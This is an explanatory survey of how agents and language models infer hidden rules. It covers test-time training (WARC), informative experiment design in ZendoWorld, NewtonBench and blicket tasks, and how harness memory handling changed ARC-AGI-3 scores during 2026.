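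Researchers use the term "out-of-distribution" for much smaller changes than a new game. *Scalable In-Context Q-Learning* (2025) trained simulated runners to reach low target speeds and tested them on higher ones. Its method beat the alternatives, but only the target speed had changed. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (2025) is closer to rule inference because its agent uses recent states and actions to infer how an unfamiliar racing car handles. The new cars change the dynamics, but the agent is still driving a car on a track.

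An agent can adapt to small changes within a skill and still fail on new tasks. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) describes MetaBFM, an agent for simulated robot arms. It became nearly perfect on six tests in which hidden settings varied within a single skill. In a larger test, it learned 45 manipulation tasks about as well as standard meta-reinforcement learning, but failed to generalise to the five tasks held out of training.

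Some benchmarks that vary the physics may not require inference at all. Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*, measure how much a predictor would gain from being told the hidden context $c$ when it already knows the current state $s$ and action $a$:

$$I(c;\, s' \mid s, a)$$

This quantity, which they call predictive headroom, is the information that the context adds about the next state $s'$. In one of their examples, a hidden wind pushes an agent across a grid. An agent in the open drifts downwind, so its position reveals the wind. Once the agent is against the downwind wall, it cannot drift, so the wind has little effect on its next state. In their simulation, the evidence in the agent's position removed 88% of the value of knowing the wind at the squares it visited. A network with no memory could therefore predict almost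 as well as one that had inferred the wind.

Moving the agent to a random square every two steps raised the headroom about ninefold. Smirnov and colleagues used agents that acted at random, so the numbers would differ for a trained policy. But success on a benchmark can count as evidence of inference only if the benchmark has headroom.

Researchers have also applied meta-training to language models, which start with far more prior knowledge. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models on five games, including Minesweeper, Wordle and Blackjack. The model played three episodes of each task with the full record of play in its input, and its reward was the number of episodes it won. On two games not used in training, a maze and the code-breaking game Mastermind, a 14-billion-parameter model matched the much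 stronger GPT-5.2 and did far better than models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

This is transfer to a new game, which the earlier agents rarely managed. But the agent has to work out a hidden code in Mastermind and a hidden map in the maze, not hidden rules. A pretrained language model has probably read about both games, so the result is better evidence of skill at gathering and using information than of an ability to discover strange rules. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) tests a narrower change, with more boxes in Sokoban and more mines in Minesweeper. The meta-trained model did worse as the puzzles got harder, but at the hardest setting it still beat the ordinarily trained model by 10 percentage points in Sokoban and 5 in Minesweeper.

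The strongest recent models can transfer some rules they pick up from demonstrations. In *ICLWorld* (2026), agents watched a video of a computer task and then did the task themselves. When the details of the task changed, weaker models' success rate fell from 84.6% to 46.2%, which suggests they had been copying the demonstrated actions. Frontier agents stayed above 85% with or without the changes. If the test had used only the demonstrated situation, the two groups would have looked much more alike.

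### WARC: learning in the weights

Onoda and colleagues took the second approach, test-time training, and measured how much experience it needs. Their model, WARC, is a 35-million-parameter transformer. It uses the last three frames and actions to predict the next frame of an ARC-AGI-3 game, one of the instruction-free grid games, but does not play the game itself. For each cell, it assigns a probability to every possible colour.

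WARC first trains on recordings of people playing 16 or 17 other games. In a new game, it predicts a frame, sees the true one, and only then learns from it:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta_t)$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is large when the model gave the true frame a low probability. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$ shows how to change each weight to reduce the loss, and $\eta$ sets the size of the change. WARC takes 20 gradient steps after every transition. It trains on the ten latest transitions and on twenty older ones picked at random, so that learning a new rule does not erase earlier ones. It also trains on rotated copies, with the movement keys relabelled to match.

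WARC receives even fewer frames as input than the Atari agents did. Anything that happened more than three frames ago can affect its prediction only through its weights.

### Exposures to criterion

Measuring what WARC has learned takes care because most of a frame stays the same from one step to the next, and a program that just copies the last frame gets 98.8% of the cells right. Onoda and colleagues therefore built MechEval, which uses logs from inside the game programs to track which mechanics fire at each step and which cells each one changes. It covers 69 mechanics across 20 games, in 279 recordings of human play that run to the end of level 2.

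Each time a mechanic fires, the model's accuracy on it is the share of changed cells whose new colour the model predicted correctly. If a rotation changes 20 cells and the model gets 15 right, its accuracy is 75%. An exposure is an earlier step at which the mechanic fired. If a tile has rotated a piece four times, the fifth rotation tests the model after four exposures.

The number of exposures to criterion is the number after which accuracy stays at or above 80% until the end of the mechanic's record. All models follow the same recorded actions, so differences in exploration don't affect the comparison.

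| Model | Accuracy before any exposure | Accuracy over all exposures | Median exposures to criterion | Mechanics that never reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WARC, with updates | 3.7% | 69.1% | 74 | 18.8% |
| WARC, frozen | 1.8% | 18.4% | 114 | 85.5% |
| WARC, with updates but no pretraining | 3.9% | 35.0% | 105 | 51.2% |
| Recurrent version, frozen | 0.8% | 24.0% | 87 | 84.1% |
| DreamerV3, with updates | 14.2% | 25.9% | 114 | 90.8% |
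| Lookup of earlier transitions | 0.1% | 32.9% | 109 | 76.8% |

Updating WARC's weights raised its accuracy from 18.4% to 69.1%. Pretraining also helped by making later learning faster, although it taught WARC almost nothing about the new mechanics directly.

The median of 74 exposures is easy to misread because a mechanic that never reaches the criterion is counted at its last exposure. For the frozen models, this column therefore mostly reflects the length of the recordings, and the final column is a better comparison. The criterion is also so strict that if accuracy is high from the tenth exposure but dips at the 73rd, perhaps because a new level shows the mechanic in a new form, the count is 74. WARC already averaged 41.9% over the first four exposures. However, a mechanic fires only about 30 times in a typical recording, so the later part of many learning curves comes only from the longer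 recordings.

The recurrent version allows a direct comparison between memory and weight updates. It reads the whole recording into a hidden state, as RL² does, while its weights stay fixed. The researchers shuffled the key labels in half of its training recordings, so it had to infer each key's function from play. It still reached the criterion on only 16% of mechanics. With weight updates added, it matched WARC. But it had trained on 16 or 17 games, while AdA trained on tasks from a pool of billions, so the result does not show that memory would do worse than weight updates after broader training.

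### Learning a rule or memorising transitions

High accuracy could come from remembering particular transitions. The lookup method in the table finds an earlier cell with the same surroundings under the same action and copies what happened there. It reached criterion on only 16 of the 69 mechanics, so most of them require more than remembered transitions.

WARC evidently learns a mechanic from that mechanic's own occurrences, rather than from getting used to a game's general look. To test this, Onoda and colleagues chose 32 mechanics and removed from WARC's practice every transition in which they fired, while keeping the number of updates the same. Accuracy on those mechanics stayed about as low as the frozen model's, 42.9 points below its level with normal practice.

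In another control, WARC learned from one person's recording and then, without further updates, predicted what happened in other people's recordings of the same game. The researchers separated actions that the first recording had shown at the same place from those it had not. After 10 to 19 exposures, accuracy on the unseen cases reached about 80% for key presses and 70% for clicks. A model that had only memorised transitions would have improved only on the seen cases. In level 2, which the first recording had not reached, key-press predictions remained largely accurate, but click accuracy was only about 40%.

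Accuracy within a single recording also depended on what was new. These figures are for 5 to 19 exposures:

| Action | Exact repeat | Known action or object, new place | New direction or object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving an object with a key | 91.7% | 86.9% | 77.3% |
| Clicking an object | 72.6% | 54.6% | 35.6% |

WARC generalises movement much better than clicking, partly because it trains on rotated copies, which build in the assumption that the four movement keys work the same way in four directions. When it trained without these copies, its predictions for new directions scored 28.0 points lower than those for exact repeats, instead of 14.5 points lower. Even when trained without them, WARC correctly predicted the first move to the left in one game after seeing a single move up.

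WARC also made errors on blocked moves at first. It learned how an object moves before it learned that the object moves only if nothing is in its way, so it tended to predict that the object would pass through the first wall it met. Of the cells that should have stayed the same, WARC correctly left only 58% unchanged, compared with 89% for the frozen model. Once the object had been blocked several times, WARC predicted these cases as well as the frozen model did.

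### From prediction to play

Onoda and colleagues combined WARC with a simple explorer to see whether better predictions lead to better play. The explorer keeps a map of the game states it has reached and the actions it has tried in each. WARC predicts the results of untried actions, looking up to two steps ahead, and the explorer usually takes the action whose predicted result differs most from anything it has seen in the level. Each version played the 25 public games ten times, with 1,000 actions per run.

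| Agent | Runs that finish level 1 | Runs that finish level 2 | Official score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explorer alone | 31.6% | 5.6% | 0.15 |
| With frozen WARC | 34.4% | 4.4% | 0.18 |
| With updated WARC | 46.0% | 8.4% | 0.46 |
| With perfect predictions | 61.6% | 26.8% | 1.39 |

The score, Relative Human Action Efficiency, runs from 0 to 100, so 0.46 is less than half of one percent of the maximum, even after tripling. Scores are this low partly because of the scoring formula. In a six-level game, an agent that finishes only the first level earns 4.8 points if it matches human efficiency and 0.19 if it needs five times as many actions.

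The updates helped the explorer choose actions. In one game, the explorer alone kept clicking tiles that did nothing, while WARC steered it towards tiles that responded. Compared with the frozen model, updated WARC finished level 1 more often in six games and less often in four. The average gain in level-1 completions was within the range of chance, but the gain in efficiency exceeded it. On the hidden games of the ARC-AGI-3 competition, the combined agent scored 0.20.

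Better prediction alone could not have closed most of the gap. For the last row of the table, the researchers replaced WARC with a copy of the game, which always gave the true next frame. The agent still scored 1.39 out of 100 and never finished a level in five of the games. It had no representation of the goal, so it treated a winning frame like any other new frame. In 20% of the decisions where some available action would have completed the level, the explorer chose a different action, either because that action looked newer or because the explorer occasionally moves at random.

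## Choosing actions that reveal the rule

An action is informative when the rules that still fit the evidence predict different results for it. The explorer that WARC guided instead preferred actions whose predicted results looked unfamiliar, which may not be informative. For example, a player who walks through a door into an unvisited room sees a new picture, but learns nothing about the rules if all the remaining rules predicted that the door would open.

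### Expected information gain

Suppose a machine lights up only when one particular object is on it. There are eight objects, each equally likely to be the right one, so the agent has eight candidate rules. The agent can put any number of objects on the machine at once. Halving the number of equally likely rules provides one bit of information, so finding the right rule takes $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits.

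If the agent puts four objects on the machine, four of the eight rules remain whether or not it lights up, so the test gives 1 bit. If the agent puts on one object, the machine lights up with probability 1/8. If it does, the agent has identified the rule and gained 3 bits. If it doesn't, seven rules remain, and the agent has gained only $\log_2(8/7)$, or about 0.19 bits. The average is $\frac{1}{8} \times 3 + \frac{7}{8} \times 0.19$, or about 0.54 bits. Putting on all eight objects gives no information, because the machine lights up under every rule.

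This average is the expected information gain. For a test $x$ with two possible results, *Playing ZendoWorld* (2026) calculates it as

$$\mathrm{EIG}(x) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the total probability of the rules that predict a "yes". The gain is highest when $p$ is one half and zero when all the rules agree.

If the agent tests four objects at once, then two, then one, it always finds the rule in three tests. Testing the objects one by one takes one to seven tests, since seven failures identify the eighth object. The average is $(1+2+3+4+5+6+7+7)/8$, or about 4.4.

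In a game, the agent must also consider how many moves a test takes. A 1-bit test at the far end of the map may take 30 moves, while a 0.54-bit test nearby takes three, so the nearby test gives far more information per move. Calculating how much information a test gives also requires a list of candidate rules. If the true rule is not on the list, the agent may choose tests that distinguish between wrong rules.

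### Four errors and how they show in a log

Repeating an action that worked is the easiest error to spot. In a game without chance, every rule consistent with the first result predicts the same result again, so the repetition gives no information. *Test-Time Deep Thinking to Explore Implicit Rules* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures repetition in two ways. Action diversity is the number of distinct actions divided by the length of the log, and the repetition rate is the share of the log taken up by the three most frequent actions. Both are rough guides, because an agent crossing a map has to press the same key many times. Repeating an action in the same situation is a clearer sign of the error, though even that can be worthwhile if the game involves chance or its measurements are noisy.

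Another error is to change several things at once and then credit the result to one of them. Suppose an agent doubles both an object's mass and its distance from another object, and the force between them halves. This result fits a force proportional to $m/d^2$, but it also fits one proportional to $m^2/d^3$. Doubling only the distance would distinguish the two, because the force would fall to a quarter under the first law and to an eighth under the second. In a log, this error appears as consecutive tests that differ in more than one respect, followed by an explanation that mentions only one. Changing several things at once is not always wrong. Putting four objects on the machine together was the best test because the agent knew that only one of them could matter.

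Seeking only confirmation is harder to notice, because each test may be new. In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule and let them propose other triples. Someone who suspected "even numbers going up by two" might try 8, 10, 12 and hear "yes". The real rule was any three increasing numbers, so 8, 10, 12 could not expose the mistake, but 1, 2, 3 would have.

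*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on a similar task. One starting triple, −9, 55, −71, fits "all odd", "the middle number is the largest", "mixed signs" and "at least one multiple of 3". For up to 45 turns, the model stated its current guess, proposed a triple and learned whether the triple fitted the hidden rule. The researchers divided the number of proposed triples that did not fit the model's guess by the number that did. In Wason's study, this ratio was 1.79 for people whose first announced rule was right and 0.24 for the others. Across the eleven combinations of model and reasoning setting tested, it ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, so all of them mostly proposed triples that fitted their guesses. Those with higher ratios tended to find the rule more often.

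The ratio is only a proxy for information gain. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge that a test that agrees with the guess can still refute it if the true rule is narrower. If the guess is "increasing numbers" and the rule is "increasing even numbers", 1, 2, 3 agrees with the guess but gets a "no". Success also depends on factors the ratio doesn't measure. When Qwen3-32B reasoned at length before answering, it solved 41% of tasks instead of 33%, although its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

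An agent stops too early if it commits to one rule while others still fit its observations. Claude 4 Sonnet did this in the AutumnBench world with the self-moving cell, where it finished exploring without recording a turn in which it pressed nothing. To find this error in a log, a researcher has to list the rules that were still possible when the agent stopped, which is practical only if the set of possible rules is small.

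### Blicket tests

Psychologists have long used such a small set of rules to study children. In a blicket test, some objects, called blickets, switch on a machine. Under an OR rule any one blicket is enough, while under an AND rule all of them must be on the machine together. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) gave adults and six language models a version with four objects. They renamed the blickets "nexioms" so that participants could not rely on knowledge of the original test.

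There are 16 possible sets of nexioms and two types of rule, which makes 32 possible explanations, or five bits. Samiei and colleagues measured what each test achieved by counting the explanations before and after it:

$$\mathrm{InfoGain}_t = \log_2\left(\frac{N_{t-1}}{N_t}\right)$$

$N_t$ is the number of explanations that still fit after test $t$. This formula measures what the test ruled out, whereas expected information gain predicts the test's value beforehand.

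Suppose objects A and B are the nexioms, and an agent tests each of the four objects alone. Under an OR rule, the machine switches on for A and B but not for C and D, which leaves only one explanation. Under an AND rule, the machine stays off all four times. Twelve explanations remain, so the agent has gained only 1.4 bits of information. To establish the AND rule, it has to test combinations. Three tests are enough if it happens to choose the right ones. For example, the machine switches on with A and B together, but stays off with B, C and D and with A, C and D.

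The table shows how often each participant identified both the nexioms and the type of rule. Each model had 24 trials per rule, and 51 people faced each rule.

| Participant | AND rule | OR rule |
|---|---|---|
| People | 67% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 100% |
| GPT-5 mini | 63% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42% | 79% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 33% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 25% | 75% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 4% | 46% |

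All of them did worse on the AND rule. GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues compared language-model agents with people in *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (2025), and *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) reports that such agents showed the same weakness that year. GPT-5 nevertheless beat the average person on both rules. In the AND trials it solved, it used an average of 10.4 tests, compared with 11.2 for successful people.

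Samiei and colleagues conclude that even strong models do worse than the top human performers on AND rules, but they define top performers as people who got everything right, so the comparison is not very informative.

A second group of people watched the tests that the first group chose. Under the AND rule, 69% of those who chose their own tests identified the nexioms, compared with 45% of those who watched, although both groups saw the same evidence. A test is probably more useful to someone who chose it to settle a particular doubt. No model took part as a watcher, so the study cannot show whether choosing tests helps models in the same way.

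### ZendoWorld

The blicket test lists every possible explanation, but an agent usually has to come up with the candidate rules itself. In ZendoWorld (July 2026), which is based on the board game Zendo, the agent looks at pictures of up to seven coloured blocks, wedges and pyramids. Some arrangements fit a hidden rule, such as "an odd number of pieces" or "at least one yellow piece on top of a cheesecake" (a wedge lying in a certain way).

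The agent starts with one picture that fits the rule and one that does not. It then designs a new arrangement and predicts whether it fits. If the prediction is right, the agent may guess the rule. If the guess is wrong, the agent receives a counterexample, an arrangement that the guessed rule misclassifies. The game ends when the agent finds the rule or reaches its limit of 30 labelled pictures.

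*Playing ZendoWorld* compares four agents on 22 rules. Three of them use GPT-5 mini:

- The vision-language agent simply receives the pictures and a prompt asking it to propose arrangements and rules.
- The Bayesian agent keeps 25 candidate rules in English and updates how likely each one is. It chooses the most informative of ten proposed arrangements.
- The program-search agent has the model name the shapes, properties and relations in the pictures, then searches for a short program that combines them.

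The fourth, called the Oracle, has a vision network trained on these scenes and has access to the formal language the designers used to write the rules. It chooses arrangements for which its leading candidate rules give different results.

| Player | Games won from pictures | Correct predictions | Games won from text descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 95.5% | 68.2% | 95.5% |
| Vision-language agent | 44.5% | 56.7% | 57.6% |
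| Program-search agent | 18.2% | 66.6% | 48.5% |
| Bayesian agent | 13.6% | 75.2% | 24.2% |
| People, six of the games | 73.3% | 53.9% | not tested |

Nineteen people played, with ten attempts at each of six games. On those same six games, the vision-language agent won 40%.

The Bayesian agent made the most correct predictions but won the fewest games. A wrong rule can label most arrangements correctly if it differs from the true rule only in unusual cases. The agents also chose which arrangements to label, and choosing easy ones raises accuracy. A player whose tests always split the possible rules evenly would predict correctly only about half the time, which is close to people's accuracy. Accuracy on self-chosen tests can therefore be high because the tests reveal little. Players also have an incentive to choose such tests, because they can guess the rule only after a correct prediction.

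To measure directly how informative the agents' tests were, the researchers replaced the pictures with exact text descriptions, so that poor vision could not affect the results. They listed the 20 most probable rules that fitted the evidence and calculated the expected information gain of each proposed arrangement. Arrangements proposed by the vision-language and Bayesian agents had a much lower expected gain than the Oracle's. After about ten examples, the two agents' expected gain was close to zero, which means that nearly all the rules remaining on the list predicted the same answer for the arrangements they proposed.

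An Oracle that proposed random arrangements had the second-highest gain. The Bayesian agent tried to maximise information but did worse than random, probably because its own list of candidate rules was poor. *Playing ZendoWorld* therefore suggests that agents should explore more randomly while they are uncertain, and rely on their hypotheses only once these are reliable. The 20 rules on the researchers' list come from the game's formal language, so an arrangement that separated two rules outside this list would count as uninformative.

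Good tests do not help if the player then revises the guess badly. In the game with the rule "at least three red pieces and exactly one pyramid", both a person and the vision-language agent had almost the right rule by their seventh guess. After a counterexample, each changed the guess too much and moved further from the right rule.

### Experiments with altered physical laws

Each test in ZendoWorld returns only a yes or a no, which gives at most one bit of information. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) lets agents take measurements in simulations of altered physical laws. It starts from 12 real laws, such as Newton's law of gravitation, and changes operators or exponents, for instance by turning a square into a cube. The agent chooses inputs, such as two masses and a distance, and receives the result as a number. A number can rule out many formulas at once, so one well-chosen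 experiment may give much more information than a yes-or-no test.

The benchmark has 108 altered laws, each in three settings. In the easiest setting, the agent measures the law's output directly. In the other two, the law is part of a larger system, so the agent might have to infer the force from how an object moves. The agent is given the system's other equations. An answer counts as correct if the formula has the right structure, whatever the values of its constants.

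GPT-5 found 72.9% of the laws overall, and Gemini 2.5 Pro found 65.0%. GPT-5 found 92.4% of the easiest laws when it measured them directly, but 29.9% of the hardest laws in the most complex systems. Models that did not reason at length before answering scored below 10% overall.

Zheng and colleagues also gave the agents a tool for running code, which should make it easier to fit formulas to data. The tool raised GPT-4.1's score from 5.3% to 16.1%, but lowered GPT-5 mini's from 51.5% to 44.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 48.3% to 37.6%. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each lost about three points.

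Zheng and colleagues suggest that stronger models scored lower because they stopped exploring too early. GPT-4.1 often used code for arithmetic, whereas GPT-5 mini mostly used it to fit functions, which can make a wrong formula look good enough. To check this explanation, they counted words that suggest exploring, such as "alternatively", and words that suggest refining, such as "confirm". The share of exploring words in Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning dropped sharply when it could run code even once. The share stayed the same in Qwen-3-235B, which the tool helped. They call this evidence suggestive, since word counts cannot show that the change in reasoning caused the lower scores.

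Small measurement errors also reduced accuracy substantially. GPT-5 mini's fell by 13–15% at a noise level of 0.0001, the lowest in the experiment. When measurements are noisy, repeating an experiment and averaging the results is useful, so never repeating a test would be a mistake.

### Prompting agents to test their ideas

Changing the instructions can reduce confirmation seeking. Jhaveri and colleagues tried two methods psychologists had developed for people. In Think-in-Opposites, the model picks one property of its last test and proposes a triple with the opposite property, such as a decreasing triple after an increasing one. In Dual-Goal, it looks for two rules at once, one for triples that fit and one for triples that don't.

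Dual-Goal and Think-in-Opposites raised the average success rate of models that reasoned before answering from 42% to 56%. They did little for models that didn't reason first, and Dual-Goal slightly lowered those models' success rate. Think-in-Opposites also raised the success rate of the reasoning version of Qwen3-32B on a blicket test from 57% to 86%.

These prompts assume that the agent already knows it is looking for a rule. In many tasks, it is trying to do something else when a hidden rule gets in the way. In the household game ALFWorld, an agent that tries to pick up a plate from across the room is told only that nothing happened. It may keep trying, because the message does not mention that it has to stand in front of an object first. Chen and colleagues built TTExplore for such cases. It divides the work between an actor and a thinker, which may be the same model with different prompts:

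1. The actor plays the game, writing a line or two of reasoning before each action.
2. After every six actions, the thinker reads the whole history.
3. If some feedback is confusing, the thinker looks for a hidden rule that would explain it. Its prompt tells it not to assume that the environment is at fault.
4. The thinker summarises progress, states its hypothesis and writes a new plan, including ways to check anything uncertain.
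5. The system adds this text to the actor's input, and the actor continues from where it was.

In one log, the command "go to outside" had failed repeatedly. The thinker suggested that the agent might not be able to get outside directly from the workshop, and proposed going through the hallway and looking around there.

Chen and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model as a specialist thinker. During training, it wrote one piece of advice for a struggling actor, which then played for up to ten more steps. The thinker received a reward of 1 if the actor's score improved and 0 otherwise. Rewarding several pieces of advice for the same final result made training less stable, because it was unclear which of them had helped.

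The researchers tested the method on five sets of text-based tasks, scoring partial progress from 0 to 100. With the specialist thinker, Llama 3 8B's average score rose from 27.8 to 46.7 and Qwen2.5-7B's from 40.9 to 54.3. The Llama agent's actions also became more varied.

Much of this gain came from the two environments used to train the thinker. In ALFWorld, Llama's score rose from 32.2 to 63.5. On a set of planning puzzles, it stayed at about 30, and Qwen's fell from 25.4 to 20.9. The thinker may have learned some of the hidden rules in training, since a rule such as having to stand in front of an object applies throughout ALFWorld. But Llama also gained 12 to 16 points in two environments outside the thinker's training, so at least some of the skill transfers.

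TTExplore took 1.4 times as long as the actor alone. Reflexion, which retries a task after reviewing each failure, took 4.7 times as long and had a similar average score. Making five separate attempts and keeping the best took 5.0 times as long but scored 66.3, compared with TTExplore's 55.5. This is possible only if the agent can start again.

TTExplore helps strong actors less. When Qwen2.5-72B served as both actor and thinker, its average rose only from 68.4 to 71.4. TTExplore also does not calculate which test would best distinguish between its hypotheses, so the quality of its experiments depends on how well the thinker chooses them.

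### Weaknesses in newer models

*Playing ZendoWorld* also reports results for newer models. As vision-language agents, Gemini 3.1 Pro won 45.5% of the games and Claude Opus 4.8 won 18.2%. Claude correctly predicted the labels of its own arrangements only 29.1% of the time, worse than a coin toss, which left it few chances to guess the rule. With program search added, each model won 36.4%. The paper does not report the information gain of these models' tests, so their losses may have come from vision errors or from forming the wrong rules rather than from choosing poor tests.

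In *CausalGame*, agents design drones and run their own experiments to find out what affects the results. The 29 frontier agents consistently failed to find the causes they needed to solve the games. But ARC Prize described GPT-6 Astra, a model from later in 2026, as forming working models, which it could hardly have done without taking informative actions.

How sensitive agents are to measurement noise remains an open question. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) reran NewtonBench in November with newer models but without noise, so its results cannot show whether those models have learned when to repeat an experiment.

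## What the agent remembers between actions and attempts

An informative test is of little use if the agent no longer has the result when it needs it. A language model's only record of its earlier moves is what the harness puts back into its input. When ARC Prize changed how its harness handled memory, GPT-6 Astra's score on the same ARC-AGI-3 games rose from 17.5% to 98.0% at one setting.

### What a harness keeps between moves

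Current models write private reasoning before each answer. Suppose that on move 12 of a game, a model works out that a key rotates a piece unless the piece touches a wall, and plans to test this at the nearest wall. If the harness deletes the reasoning after the move, then on move 13 the model can still see that it pressed the key and that the picture changed. It can't see its hypothesis or its plan, so it has to work out both again.

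According to OpenAI, ARC Prize's harness in July 2026 kept a record of past moves with brief notes but discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at most 42 grids fit within that limit, even at one character per cell. In a long game, the model therefore lost its early observations as well as its reasoning about them.

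ARC Prize now reports scores for two harnesses, described in its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. In the Standard harness, every model gets the same minimal interface and carries forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features a provider has built for its own models. For GPT-6 Astra, it preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next. When the conversation grows too long, it replaces older material with a shorter version, called compaction, instead of cutting it off.

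### Scores from March to December 2026

An ARC-AGI-3 score means little unless the reader knows which set of games and which harness were used. The 25 public games are easier than the 55 Semi-Private ones. With the same harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public set and 7.8% on the Semi-Private set.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the verified record on the Semi-Private set rose from 0.51% in March to 7.78% in July. Between those months, ARC Prize measured 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports an official score of 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, four times the previous record. ARC Prize published GPT-6 Astra's scores in September, and Faisal reports the results it released on 4 December.

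| Month | Model | Set | Official or Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | Semi-Private | 0.51% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | Semi-Private | 0.43% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-Private | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Semi-Private | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Semi-Private | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Not stated | 70.3% | 100% |
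| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | Not stated | 81.2% | – |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | Not stated | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Faisal does not say which set of games the December scores come from, though the foundation's earlier official scores used the Semi-Private games. The official harness used in the spring and summer may also differ in detail from September's Standard harness.

Lost memory cannot fully explain the low scores in March. Without the Provider Adapter, the best score still rose from 0.51% to 81.2% in about eight months, so the models must have become much better at these games, at taking useful notes, or both. The table cannot show how the spring models would have scored if the harness had preserved their reasoning.

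### The same model with and without its reasoning

OpenAI investigated because GPT-5.6 Sol's official score seemed too low for a model that had beaten long commercial games. It ran the model on the public set with retained reasoning and compaction switched on. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about one-sixth as much output. It also reasoned more briefly before each move, with its earlier conclusions still available. In one game, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels, while no frontier model had got past the first with the official harness.

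The scoring formula squares action efficiency, so an agent could roughly triple its score by completing the same levels in 41% fewer actions. The tripled score therefore does not mean that the model learned three times as much. OpenAI gives no separate scores for the two settings, so their relative importance is unknown. Lost memory accounted for part of GPT-5.6 Sol's trouble, but even with its memory restored, the model scored 38.3%, below the 48% that OpenAI estimates for the average human tester.

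The later results for GPT-6 Astra are stronger evidence because ARC Prize ran the tests itself, on Semi-Private games. It tested the model at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
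| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

Going from low to maximum effort raised the score by 45 points in the Standard harness but by less than one point with the Provider Adapter. Much of the extra reasoning in the Standard harness may therefore have gone into recovering conclusions the model had already reached, although the 98% score with the Provider Adapter left little room for improvement.

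The Standard score was twice as high with reasoning switched off as with low reasoning effort, and ARC Prize does not explain why. One possibility is that the model then does more of its thinking in its visible output, which the harness can carry forward.

Preserving the reasoning also saved tokens and time. On the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both harnesses, across public and Semi-Private games, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and finished about 3.7 times as fast.

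At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. On the hardest levels, that baseline is based only on the few people who succeeded. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model understands a game's mechanics, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected AI to need far more exploratory actions than people, even in the games the AI solved.

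### Other ways of keeping a record

Some developers have given the models more elaborate memory. In August, NVIDIA (2026) used Claude Opus 5 in a system called AVO (Agentic Variation Operators) to complete all 183 levels of the 25 public games, scoring 100%. AVO combines the model with a persistent memory, tools for writing and running code, and a supervisor that can step in when progress stalls. NVIDIA originally used AVO to speed up programs that run on graphics chips.

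NVIDIA describes this as raising Opus 5 from a baseline of 30% to 100%. But 30% matches the model's official score on the harder Semi-Private games, so part of the difference comes from playing easier games. The rest could come from the memory, the tools or the supervisor.

The ARC Prize 2026 competition used fully private games, and all its winning entries are open-source programs that run without internet access. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 part with 72.56%, according to Faisal, and nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize.

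The three agents that led the competition at the end of June handled memory quite simply, as ARC Prize describes. Tufa Labs' agent, The Duck, used a 27-billion-parameter model and played by writing and running Python code. To keep its input short, it deleted all but the initial instructions and the recent history. The runner-up, Reki, rewrote a reflection on the game about every ten steps. It also tracked which types of object never responded to a click, and stopped clicking on them for the rest of the level. The third agent, forge, kept a similar reflection.

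So the agent that forgot the most came first, but it also used a different model and was the only one of the three that wrote code. Tufa Labs itself credits better base models and the use of images. The entry by Alexis Fox and co-authors, which won the competition's prize for papers, instead stores everything the model saw and did, and lets the model search that record with code. This can keep the input short without losing early observations that turn out to matter.

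### Which harness is the fair test

OpenAI argues that a benchmark score always depends on the harness, the settings and the prompt as well as the model. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, and they run that way in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. On this view, a harness that deletes that earlier reasoning tests the model under conditions few users will encounter.

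ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a like-for-like comparison. Every model gets the same interface and all the information needed to solve the game, but must write down what it will need later. The foundation believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to cope with this.

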